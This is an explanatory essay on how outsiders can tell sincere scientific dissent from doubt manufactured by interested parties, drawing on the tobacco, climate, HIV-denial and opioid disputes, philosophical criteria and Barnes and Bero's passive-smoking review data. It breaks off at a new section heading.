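# Telling genuine expert dissent from manufactured doubt in disputes over scientific risk

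## Two disputes and the outsider's problem

When scientists warn that a product or technology is dangerous, some qualified people usually disagree. Dissent here means a qualified person's objection to a conclusion that most experts in the field accept, and science depends on it. Manufactured doubt is doubt that an interested party organises or spreads about a finding to delay action. The two can look much the same to outsiders, because in both a person with good credentials argues that the evidence is weaker than the majority thinks. Journalists, jurors, legislators and voters have to decide how much weight to give that person, and few of them can assess the science themselves.

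The best-known cases are the disputes over whether cigarettes cause lung cancer and whether humans cause global warming. The same difficulty now arises with AI risk, on which experts are split. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, especially through humans losing control of it.

### Cigarettes

In December 1953, the heads of all but one of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. (PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, and TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* to 14 December.) Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's existence. They hired Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country. They also agreed that no company would advertise its brand as less dangerous than the others, according to evidence summarised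 in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in the federal government's fraud case against the industry.

*How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) describes how Hill & Knowlton settled on a method. The firm's staff distrusted advertising, which everyone knows to be self-interested, whereas science had a reputation for disinterestedness. They rejected personal attacks on researchers as shortsighted, along with blanket assurances of safety. Instead they looked for scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, criticised statistical methods or had proposed other causes of cancer. Such sceptics already existed, and the firm tried to find the most vocal of them.

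The public result was *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), which the Tobacco Industry Research Committee ran as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country on 4 January 1954. Its sponsors were fourteen companies and associations of growers and warehouse owners. They conceded that doctors "of professional standing" had run the mouse experiments then in the news, but said other eminent doctors questioned what those experiments meant. The sponsors wrote that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on which was the real one, and that there was no proof against cigarettes. They also argued that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. They promised to pay for research through a joint committee, with a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge and an advisory board of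 scientists with no stake in the industry.

Much of this would have seemed reasonable to a careful reader in 1954. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the trial judgment in the fraud case, found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. A scientist who doubted the link was therefore, strictly, a dissenter in 1970 but not in 1954. The companies' public position hardly changed in the meantime, and they went on calling the matter an open question for more than forty years.

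In private, the manufacturers did not think the question was open. The D.C. Circuit summarised trial evidence that they knew from the 1950s onwards, with growing certainty, that smoking causes disease. They had set up the research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and the Tobacco Institute, and had filled both boards with their own executives. The two bodies issued misleading press releases and paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits.

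Some employees put the strategy in writing. In 1969 someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, probably a brand marketing supervisor, drafted a nine-page proposal to print defensive text about smoking and health in cigarette advertisements. The draft, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes, contains the words "Doubt is our product", which later became the slogan for the whole subject. The writer reasoned that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" already in the public's mind. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Institute* quotes a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, wrote of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

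Outsiders got their first good look at such papers in the mid-1990s. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm serving Brown & Williamson, stole a set of documents, and two lawyers leaked them to Congress. Williams's documents also reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, from an unknown source called "Mr. Butts", and later appeared on the internet. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the first scholarly papers on the documents, published that July. Litigation then forced the companies to release far more, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million items from tobacco companies. A 1998 settlement with the states dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. In 2006, after a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Kessler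 found that the companies had run an illegal racketeering enterprise, and the appeals court upheld most of that finding in 2009.

The Frank Statement was published forty-one years before the 1995 papers. In the years between, anyone deciding whether to smoke or whether to put a warning on the packet had to judge the sceptical scientists without seeing the companies' files.

### Climate

The dispute over global warming followed a similar course, though outsiders learned of the planning sooner. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed binding cuts in emissions and stressed the uncertainty of the science. In April 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the trade body of the US oil industry, drafted a communications plan. The group wanted the public and the press to see climate science as uncertain,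 and it proposed to recruit and train scientists not yet visible in the debate. The New York Times reported the plan that same month, nine years after the coalition began its work.

In a 2002 memo, Frank Luntz, a Republican political consultant, told clients that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, and that their opinions would change if they came to think the science was settled. An opinion piece in Project Syndicate cites the memo as proof that the fossil fuel industry and its allies had adopted the tobacco industry's method of keeping people arguing about the science so that they never get to the policy. It describes the same pattern among makers of lead, mercury, benzene and other toxic substances. The memo supports only part of this argument, because it is good evidence of how political operatives meant to use scientific disagreement but no evidence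 of what any particular sceptical scientist believed or who paid for the work.

Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, a review of research on campaigns to manufacture doubt, notes that scholars most often establish the motive from "smoking gun" documents, often leaked planning reports, and less often from inconsistencies in what the campaigners said. Until such a document turns up, mainstream scientists look dogmatic if they refuse to debate the sceptics, but if they agree, the audience assumes that the field has two equal sides. The audience then has to judge between two people with doctorates who contradict each other.

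### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard treatment of this predicament in *Experts* (2001), where he calls it the novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether a layperson, while remaining a layperson, can be justified in trusting one of two rival experts more than the other. A scientist can compare a colleague's claims with his or her own views on the subject, but a novice has no such views, or none firm enough to rely on.

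Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too bleak, and compared the layperson to a juror judging an eyewitness. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether the witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may have other reasons to think that this expert's case is better founded than the rival's.

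This is possible because not everything relevant to a dispute is technical. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can assess, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check. Whether tumours in mice are evidence about lung cancer in people is an esoteric question, while who paid for the laboratory is exoteric, provided the payer has not hidden it. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric over time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with astronomical training can check it, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to.

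He lists five sources of evidence on which a novice might draw:

1. the arguments the two experts give
2. the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The experts' arguments are the natural place to start, but they are often the least useful evidence because a novice can't judge most of the premises. A novice can still notice whether one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, which is some sign of who knows more. Goldman is warier of speed and polish because coaching can supply both. The tobacco case supports his caution, since the industry's joint bodies trained company representatives in a coordinated message. Credentials are easier to look up, but they seldom separate the two sides once a dispute has reached the newspapers, and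 the Frank Statement's sponsors could cite eminent doctors too.

Interests are more telling, and Goldman notes that they can bias an honest expert's judgment as well as lead an expert to lie. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. But interests help a novice choose between two experts only when they differ noticeably, and a bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overselling results to win grants, is hard to spot from outside. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources. They rest on claims that a novice could not check when the expert made them but can check now. However, novices seldom have these records to hand.

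### Why a head count can mislead

Agreement needs more care, because counting experts is what most people do first. Goldman shows with a little probability theory that the count alone can be worthless. Suppose expert X believes some hypothesis H. How far this should move a novice depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

When the novice learns that Y believes H as well, the first ratio has to be multiplied by a second:

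P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both of these probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no further evidence. The ratio is still 1 if Y sides with X only 80 per cent of the time, or 40, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. The novice therefore needs some reason to think that Y would have been less likely to agree if X had been wrong.

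For example, suppose X is four times as likely to believe H if H is true as if it is false, and the novice starts at even odds. Learning that X believes H raises the novice's confidence in H to 80 per cent. If a second expert who is equally reliable and fully independent agrees, it rises to about 94 per cent. If the second expert merely echoes X, it stays at 80 per cent, and a hundred more echoes would not change it.

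The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts influence one another may presume they are independent and count how many take each side. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field very commonly take ideas from the same third parties. That seems right, and it applies to majorities as much as to minorities. A scientific consensus has weight to the extent that its members ran their own experiments or looked for holes in one another's reasoning. Goldman thinks a novice may often presume that scientists have done so. That presumption may be enough to settle whom to trust when nearly all of them agree, but it may not be when the numbers are closer, and a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one.

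In the tobacco dispute, a head count would have misled a novice in two ways. First, the research council and the Tobacco Institute looked separate, and for secondhand smoke the companies jointly created a third body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, to give their studies what the D.C. Circuit called "the appearance of independence". All three answered to the same companies. Second, the sceptics whom Hill & Knowlton sought out may well have reached their opinions independently of each other, but their doubts were still weak evidence. In a country with many thousands of doctors and scientists, a firm with a budget can find a dozen doubters whether or not cigarettes cause cancer, so hearing from them tells the novice very little.

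### Four markers

Observers of the tobacco and climate disputes came to rely on a few signs, here called markers, that an outsider can check without judging the science. Four markers recur, and each draws on one or more of Goldman's sources.

| Marker | What the outsider checks | Goldman's source |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who pays the scientist, and what the payer stands to gain or lose | Interests and biases |
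| Publication record | Whether the scientist has published peer-reviewed research on the question in dispute | Credentials and the appraisals of other experts |
| Testable predictions | Whether the scientist will state in advance, perhaps with money at stake, what would show the claim to be wrong | Arguments, and the raw material of a track record |
| Later vindication | Whether the scientist's earlier claims proved right, for roughly the reasons given | Track record |

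The table has no row for agreement because the outsider usually knows where the majority stands and wants to know whether a particular dissenter still deserves a hearing. The markers also become available at different times. An outsider in 1954 could in principle have asked who was paying a scientist and what that scientist had published. A prediction takes years to test, and a dissenter may be vindicated long after the decision has been made. All four markers help the outsider judge how far to trust the speaker, which is a separate question from whether the speaker is right, since a scientist paid by a cigarette company can make a sound point about statistics.

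## What makes doubt manufactured

A scientist on a cigarette company's payroll may make a sound point about statistics and believe it. So there are three separate questions to ask about a dissenter: is the speaker sincere, is the argument sound, and is a sponsor organising the doubt? People confuse them because the tobacco companies, in their later campaign, said things they knew to be false, made bad arguments, and paid for the whole operation. In other disputes, and even in the early years of that one, some of the answers count against the dissenter and others do not.

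### Sincerity, soundness and sponsorship

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and each has at least a plausible case.

| Sincere? | Sound? | Sponsor? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Marshall and Warren, who argued against prevailing opinion that bacteria cause stomach ulcers |
| Yes | No | No | Joseph Weber on gravitational-wave detectors, early 1990s |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Doctors who thought in 1954 that the mouse experiments did not settle the matter, and whom the Frank Statement's sponsors invoked |
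| Yes | No | Yes | Climate sceptics who believe what they write, and whose papers think tanks promote |
| No | Yes | Yes | Cigarette companies saying around 1960 that scientists had not reached agreement |
| No | No | Yes | The same companies saying so in the 1980s |
| No | Yes | No | An imagined researcher who backs an unpopular hypothesis only for the credit, and turns out to be right |
| No | No | No | The same researcher, if the hypothesis fails |

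The tobacco cases differ mainly in their dates. Before the consensus of 1964, a company could truthfully say that scientists had not agreed, whatever its own staff had concluded, but the same statement was false twenty years later.

*Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (Weinel, 2008) describes how Weber, a pioneer in the search for gravitational waves, lobbied members of the US Congress against funding LIGO, a laser detector that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Weber claimed that the metal-bar detectors he had invented in the 1960s were just as sensitive. He could point to a 1984 paper with new calculations and a 1989 paper reporting that his detector and one in Italy had both registered a supernova. Almost everyone else in the field thought he was wrong. He had his own invention to defend, but he was not working for a client, so his lobbying differed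 from a sponsor's campaign.

The two cases are imagined because someone who privately disbelieves a claim and has no sponsor leaves no planning memos to leak. Such people don't necessarily harm science. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that researchers who want credit as well as truth can serve a field better than pure truth-seekers, because they spread out over more lines of research.

Doubt is manufactured when an interested party is behind it, so the scientists involved may be sincere or even right. Philosophers have mostly tried to define something slightly different, namely dissent that gets in the way of knowledge or that scientists may fairly stop answering. But they built their definitions with tobacco and climate in mind, and they ran into the same difficulty an outsider has.

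### Bad faith and a conflict of interest

Most people start with motive. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes wrote *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), an influential history of the tobacco and climate campaigns, with Erik Conway. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* summarises her later view that dissent is inappropriate when the dissenting scientists both act in bad faith and have a conflict of interest, meaning that acceptance of the majority view could cost them or their industry sponsors money. The cigarette companies met both conditions.

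In an interview for Real Organic Project's *Episode #243*, Oreskes says the contrarian scientists she studied allied themselves with the industries because they were convinced that a government that regulated cigarettes and pesticides would soon be running people's whole lives. She thinks people can disagree about regulation in good faith, but she accuses these scientists of bad faith for saying they didn't believe the science instead of openly arguing against regulation. *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science* (Oreskes and Conway, 2022) similarly traces the hostility of American conservatives in general toward science back to their hostility toward market regulation. If that is right, ideology can lead people to manufacture doubt without being paid, and an outsider who looks only for a financial conflict of interest will sometimes find nothing.

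Bad faith is also harder to define than it looks. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists who produced results contradicting the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Most readers will feel that something is wrong with this, and Biddle and Leuschner agree, but they find it surprisingly hard to say what. Wanting a particular result isn't enough to make the offer wrong, since scientists working within an established theory usually know what result they are hoping for. A political motive alone isn't enough either, for Kitcher's reason. A scientist who cared only about politics or money, and not about truth, would be a danger to knowledge. But Biddle and Leuschner decline to base a definition on such people, because some climate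 sceptics believe what they say and because outsiders can seldom establish that anyone has a single motive.

de Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, presses the objection further. ("Agnotological" practices are those that produce ignorance.) Someone with disgraceful motives can still do sound research, she argues, and if the research is unsound then the unsoundness is what is wrong with it. It is also unclear whose motives count, since one study may involve dozens of researchers, and other people will use the results for purposes of their own. Some philosophers have suggested inferring bad faith from outward signs: a financial interest, an appeal to the public rather than to colleagues, or criticism with no positive alternative. De Melo-Martín thinks all three are unreliable. Plenty of scientists with financial interests do honest work.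 Groups that scientists refuse to hear sometimes go to the public because it is the only way to get scientists' attention. And a flaw in a study is worth pointing out even for someone who has nothing better to offer.

Some campaigns did great harm without fitting the description at all. The most serious is HIV denial, the view that HIV does not cause AIDS and, in some versions, that the drugs prescribed for AIDS cause its symptoms. Its leading scientific defender was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist. In 1994 a clinical trial showed that the drug AZT cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV by about half. South Africa's government planned to introduce it at pilot sites in every province but shelved the plan in late 1998, saying the money would do more good in education and prevention. A year later President Thabo Mbeki told parliament's second chamber that a large scientific literature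 showed AZT to be dangerously toxic, and advised members to look it up on the internet. The dispute went on until 2003, when, by Weinel's account, the courts forced the government to provide the drug.

The companies with money at stake sold AIDS drugs, and HIV denial cost them sales. So there was no industrial conflict of interest of the kind Oreskes describes, and we need not assume that Duesberg was pretending. Whether the doubt was manufactured depends on how one judges Mbeki's government, which spread it and delayed treatment. Weinel declines to guess at Mbeki's reasons, arguing that it would take a forensic effort to find out what Mbeki was thinking.

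As Miller notes, Oreskes allows that industry-funded science can be valuable as long as scientists disclose their conflicts of interest and the normal rules of criticism still operate. If so, we distinguish genuine dissent from manufactured doubt by those rules rather than by motive.

### Refusing to take up criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino describes those rules in her account of science. She holds that criticism within a community is what makes scientific knowledge objective, so the community should cultivate dissent. In return, dissenters must respond to their critics. They lose their standing if they ignore criticism and keep repeating the same view, much as the tobacco companies did.

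Longino's condition concerns conduct, which an outsider can check more easily than motive. But someone has to judge whether a dissenter has failed to respond or has responded and remained unconvinced, and the people best placed to judge are usually the dissenter's opponents. It is also unclear when the majority may stop answering objections, which matters when a sponsor can pay for new ones indefinitely. Kirstin Borgerson, defending Longino, suggests separating the certainty needed for knowledge from the lower certainty needed for action. If governments did not wait for certainty, nobody would gain much by undermining it. Miller replies that this may be good advice for governments, but that the theory still needs a criterion for when a scientific question is closed.

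Weinel tries to supply a stopping rule. He calls a scientific controversy counterfeit if it fails any one of four tests:

1. The claim has to aim at continuity with existing science. (A book chapter attributing HIV to aliens and the Illuminati, which South Africa's health minister circulated to provincial health departments, does not.)
2. The person who starts the controversy needs relevant expertise, from training or from long contact with experts or practice.
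3. Someone has to have done actual research in support of the claim.
4. Experts in the field have to be still arguing about it.

Mbeki failed the expertise test because he had mostly read papers and websites on his own. Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, failed the research test. He told a press conference in 1998 that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, but he and his colleagues had written in their article on twelve children that they had not proved an association. Weber passed three of the tests but failed the last because his colleagues had rejected his claims during the 1980s.

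But an outsider could hardly have known that about Weber. His colleagues had refuted him in conversation at conferences but had not bothered to do so in print. Leonid Grischuk's published refutation came out only in 1992, and according to Weinel, its real purpose was to show Congress that Weber had no case. A congressional aide who went to the library would have found two papers by Weber and one against him. So this test works only for someone who can ask an insider, and the aide must still choose which insider to trust. Weinel's tests also pick out arguments that are not live within science whether the cause is a company's money, a president's reading or one physicist's stubbornness, so they don't settle the question about sponsors.

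### Who pays for a mistake

Biddle and Leuschner focus on the consequences of error rather than on the dissenter. They start from inductive risk, the harm that follows if someone wrongly accepts or rejects a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must always decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug has no serious side effects needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

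This makes it harder to accuse anyone of bias. If every scientist has to weigh one kind of error against another, a company's scientists can say that they weigh them differently. Biddle and Leuschner borrow their answer from Torsten Wilholt, who points to shared conventions about how much error to tolerate. These conventions, often tacit, let scientists rely on results from people they have never met. Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles oestrogen, used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made harm harder to find. This broke toxicology's convention of choosing animals that respond to the type of substance under study.

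On this basis Biddle and Leuschner say that dissent from a hypothesis is "epistemically detrimental", meaning that it impedes the growth of knowledge, if four conditions all hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
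4. The two sorts of risk fall largely on different parties.

Smoking meets all four. If the sceptics were wrong, smokers and the people around them would die, and the companies would keep their profits in the meantime.

According to Biddle and Leuschner, unfairly distributed risks can damage knowledge as well as people because of what powerful people do with dissent. If someone published a bad paper against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, physicists would ignore it and carry on, because no powerful group stands to gain from it. Climate scientists could not do the same when Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked the "hockey stick" graph in 2003 and 2005. The graph shows a sharp rise in northern temperatures in the twentieth century. Biddle and Leuschner hold that the critics' research was deeply flawed and that specialists quickly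 dismissed it. Yet a senator used the first paper to oppose a climate bill, and in June 2005 Congressman Joe Barton wrote to Michael Mann, one of the graph's authors, demanding his funding sources, data, computer code and a history of his research. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost research time. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, a later extension of the account, adds that criticism of this kind can also foster intellectual vices in the people who work amid it.

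Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann attacked this account in their book *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), and Miller sets out their objections. One is that HIV denial and doubts about childhood vaccines go against the interests of drug companies, so they don't meet the account's conditions about producers. Even climate scepticism doesn't fit neatly, because it helps oil companies but hurts companies that sell alternative energy. These cases make the account less useful, but they don't refute it, because Biddle and Leuschner claim only that their four conditions are enough together, not that all harmful dissent must meet them. Miller thinks the difficulty arises because the producer in a dispute may be selling either the cause of the problem or its solution.

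The other objection is that the two sides often agree on a standard and disagree about who broke it. Biddle and Leuschner mainly charge McIntyre and McKitrick with discarding a real pattern in the data as noise. Whether that pattern was signal or noise was the point in dispute, and a reader who can't follow the statistics has to take someone's word for it. The charge may well be correct, but it is an esoteric statement in Goldman's sense, so a novice who knows the condition still can't tell whether it has been met.

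Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, remove conditions from the account to accommodate the cases that don't fit. They argue that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do damage, and that the core of damaging dissent is that someone produces skewed science and someone spreads it effectively among the public. Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, explains that skewed science and effective publicity do damage under a wide range of conditions. In a particular case, the damage might not have happened without large sums of money, a political agenda or a serious danger, but these factors matter only in certain circumstances.

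On this account, HIV denial now correctly counts as manufactured doubt, since the research behind it was poor and a president gave it an audience. But the account no longer distinguishes a deliberate campaign from a mistake. Amadi accepts that skewed science can result from error or incompetence, so an honest but incompetent researcher who attracts publicity does the same kind of damage as the Tobacco Institute. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect knowledge, because confusion is harmful whatever its source, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an interested party is behind the confusion. And because "skewed" means departing from the accepted methods of science, a novice still has to settle the argument about standards before applying the account.

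### Explaining the consensus

Miller also treats unfair risks as part of the problem, but he does not assume that producers are always the ones who benefit. He considers dissent inappropriate if it fails any of three conditions. First, the process that produced the dissent must be politically legitimate, as must any process that made it a basis for public action. Massive lobbying, for example, could violate this condition. Second, the risks of relying on the dissent, if it is wrong, must fall fairly on different groups in society. Third, the researchers must use workable standards of evidence.

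Miller uses "workable" to mean within a sensible range. Scientists commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. They could have settled on 6 per cent or 4.6, but not on 45, because then they could hardly tell a real effect from an accident. Miller is less attached to the exact conventions than Biddle and Leuschner are. The 5 per cent rule treats a false alarm as a worse error than a missed danger, so it puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a substance is harmful, which may be unfair in some cases. Researchers also must not design a study so that an unwelcome result can't appear. In 2001 an industry scientist fed ladybirds on maize genetically modified to kill rootworms, and after eight days nearly all of them were dead. In the next experiment the scientist stopped recording after seven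 days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds.

The fairness condition runs into trouble when the two sides disagree about where the danger lies. Doctors thought that withholding AZT put patients at risk, while HIV deniers thought that giving it did. Each side could accuse the other of imposing unfair risks. In such cases Miller tells policymakers to go by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, and he offers a way to find out: ask what best explains the fact that the experts agree. They might agree for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence, or by luck, or because someone has misled them. If none of these explains the consensus well, knowledge is the best explanation left. Three features support that conclusion:

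- the experts mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions
- the evidence appears to come from a variety of methods
- the people who agree are socially varied, for example men and women, researchers in public and private employment, liberals and conservatives

This is the most useful part of his account for novices, because they can find out whether a consensus includes government scientists, company scientists and people of opposing politics. That diversity also bears on Goldman's point about counting how many experts agree, because people with different employers and politics are less likely to be repeating one another's views.

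Miller then explains the dissent in the same way. He thinks the best explanation of HIV denial is the personal investment of a few scientists, above all Duesberg, and the political support they found, though he doesn't set out the evidence. This comes close to the problem that made the bad-faith definition fail, because personal investment is a fact about someone's mind. Scientists in the majority have careers and reputations invested too. His verdict on HIV still holds, mainly because the case for the consensus is strong and broad, and that case would be enough without any theory about Duesberg.

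Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, grants that conditions like Miller's may work for egregious cases but doubts that they settle difficult ones, such as the dispute over bisphenol A. Some commentators believe that the chemical industry has heavily influenced people who doubt that bisphenol A is harmful, and that these doubters ignore compelling independent evidence. Others say the science is more complicated and that nobody should dismiss the doubters out of hand. Elliott expects the two groups to disagree just as much about whether the doubters meet Miller's conditions. That seems right, because the conditions include the words "fair" and "legitimate", and people with different values will disagree about how to apply them.

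### When industry backs the consensus

All these definitions assume that the majority is warning of a risk and that the interested party disputes the warning. But de Melo-Martín gives two cases in which companies helped build the majority view.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the sugar industry sponsored research that pointed to fat and cholesterol as the main causes of coronary heart disease. Documents that emerged later suggest that this helped keep attention off sugar. Johns and Oppenheimer challenged that history in 2018, so it is less secure than the tobacco story. If the history is right, though, it is a problem for anyone who relies on the quality of research to identify manufactured doubt. Fat does play a part in heart disease, and de Melo-Martín thinks the sponsored results were arguably sound. On this account, the damage came from the studies' failure to examine sugar's role.

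The opioid case did far more harm and began with a legitimate complaint. Many patients in the 1990s were not getting adequate treatment for pain, and in 1996 the American Pain Society proposed that doctors treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", alongside others such as pulse and temperature. Other medical societies, the veterans' health system and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, supported the campaign. Meanwhile, drug companies were marketing opioids for long-term use in patients without cancer. They played down the risk of addiction, exaggerated the benefits, paid for publications and talks by doctors, and influenced the guidelines other doctors followed.

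A doctor who warned about addiction at that time would have been the dissenter. The companies would not have fit Oreskes's definition, because they were profiting from acceptance of the majority view. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions apply to dissent from a hypothesis, and the companies were not dissenting, although patients bore the risks and producers made the profits, as Biddle and Leuschner describe. Le Bihan and Amadi's account fits opioids better than sugar, because the opioid companies skewed the evidence and spread it widely, while the evidence on sugar may not have been skewed at all.

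Miller's account covers the opioid consensus, since he allows for experts who agree because someone has systematically misled them. But his tests might not have caught it in, say, 1998, because professional societies, a government health service and an accrediting body would have looked like a varied group. To see that their agreement was less independent than it appeared, an outsider would have had to trace who paid for the articles and lectures they relied on.

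Elliott reports that environmental policy scholars speak of "manufactured consensus" when someone claims that scientists agree although reasonable opposing views exist. The phrase is open to abuse, since any dissenter can use it against any majority. But the opioid case shows that consensus can be manufactured, and that an outsider should ask about the sponsors on both sides.

### Reliable enough, and early enough

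De Melo-Martín's objections to particular criteria rest on a general argument. To prevent the harm that manufactured doubt does, she argues, a criterion must be reliable enough not to condemn honest research and must work before the damage is done, and none of the proposed criteria does both. The tobacco companies' files are overwhelming evidence of bad faith, but they came out decades too late. Signs that outsiders can see at the start, such as a financial interest, are also common in honest research.

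One reply is that a criterion need not be very reliable for every purpose, and de Melo-Martín accepts much of it. If scientists use the criterion only to pick out research for closer scrutiny, mistakes do little harm, because scientists scrutinise research anyway and a good study will survive it. Ignoring research is riskier, because scientists may miss an objection that would have corrected them, especially in a field whose members all have similar backgrounds and assumptions. Banning research, or cutting off its funding and keeping it out of journals, requires the most reliable criterion. She expects the mistakes to fall most heavily on marginalised groups and on people who question a field's usual methods.

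A criterion can help readers choose which papers to read with extra care and still be far too inaccurate for deciding which to suppress. Suppose that 10 out of 100 dissenting papers come from an organised campaign, and that a criterion correctly flags 80 per cent of those but also flags 20 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 8 campaign papers and 18 honest ones. Nearly a third of the 26 flagged papers come from the campaign, compared with a tenth of the original hundred, so the list is quite helpful for deciding what to read closely. But suppressing everything on it would remove more than two honest papers for every campaign paper.

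De Melo-Martín also worries that none of these measures would prevent much harm, even with a perfect criterion. Scientists and historians have repeatedly exposed the flaws and funding of climate scepticism, yet much of the public still misjudges how far scientists agree. Exposure takes up researchers' time and gives sceptics more publicity, but ignoring a well-funded campaign lets it spread unanswered. Bans are hard to enforce in a democracy when the money is private. She would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that manufactured doubt persuades fewer people. She also suspects that much apparent confusion about science is really disagreement about values, since a person can accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a carbon limit because of its cost or unfairness.

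Better institutions would help, but as Elliott points out, they take years to build, and journalists and policymakers have to decide in the meantime whom to listen to. A voter or juror can decide how much weight to give a particular scientist without banning anything. A fairly unreliable sign can justify scrutiny, such as reading that scientist's claims more sceptically or looking for a second source with a different funder, but refusing to listen at all requires much better evidence.

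## What a scientist's funding shows

Reviews of passive smoking reached different conclusions, even though review articles summarise other people's research and so ought to roughly agree when they cover the same subject. Barnes and Bero (1998) investigated why in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings and found 106 English-language reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the article. The assessors and one of the researchers also sorted the articles by conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the author had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

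Their counts, together with those in BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), give this table:

| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 39 | 67 | 106 |

Among affiliated authors, the odds of finding passive smoking harmless were 29 to 2, or 14.5. Among the rest they were 10 to 65, or about 0.15. Dividing the larger figure by the smaller gives the crude odds ratio:

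(29 / 2) / (10 / 65) = (29 × 65) / (2 × 10) ≈ 94

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, in case the industry's authors were writing worse articles or writing them earlier. The ratio changed little, to 88.4, and none of the other factors was associated with the conclusion. The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the two affiliated reviews that found harm. If there had been three, the crude ratio would have been about 61. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, but even a ratio of 16.4 would be a very strong association.

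Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The BMJ reported that authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" than others to find passive smoking harmless, but 88 was the odds ratio. The proportions were 94 per cent for affiliated authors and 13 per cent for the others, so affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion.

Passive smoking does harm health, so the table shows that 94 per cent of affiliated authors and 13 per cent of the others were wrong. Those percentages are the denominators in Goldman's ratio. The numerator, the share who would call passive smoking harmless if it really were, can't exceed 100 per cent, so the ratio is at most 1.07 for affiliated authors (31 / 29) and at most 7.5 for the others (75 / 10). A reader who started at even odds and read one reassuring review should have put the probability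 that passive smoking is harmless at no more than 52 per cent if the reviewer had industry ties, but could have gone as high as 88 per cent if not.

### Meat and medicines

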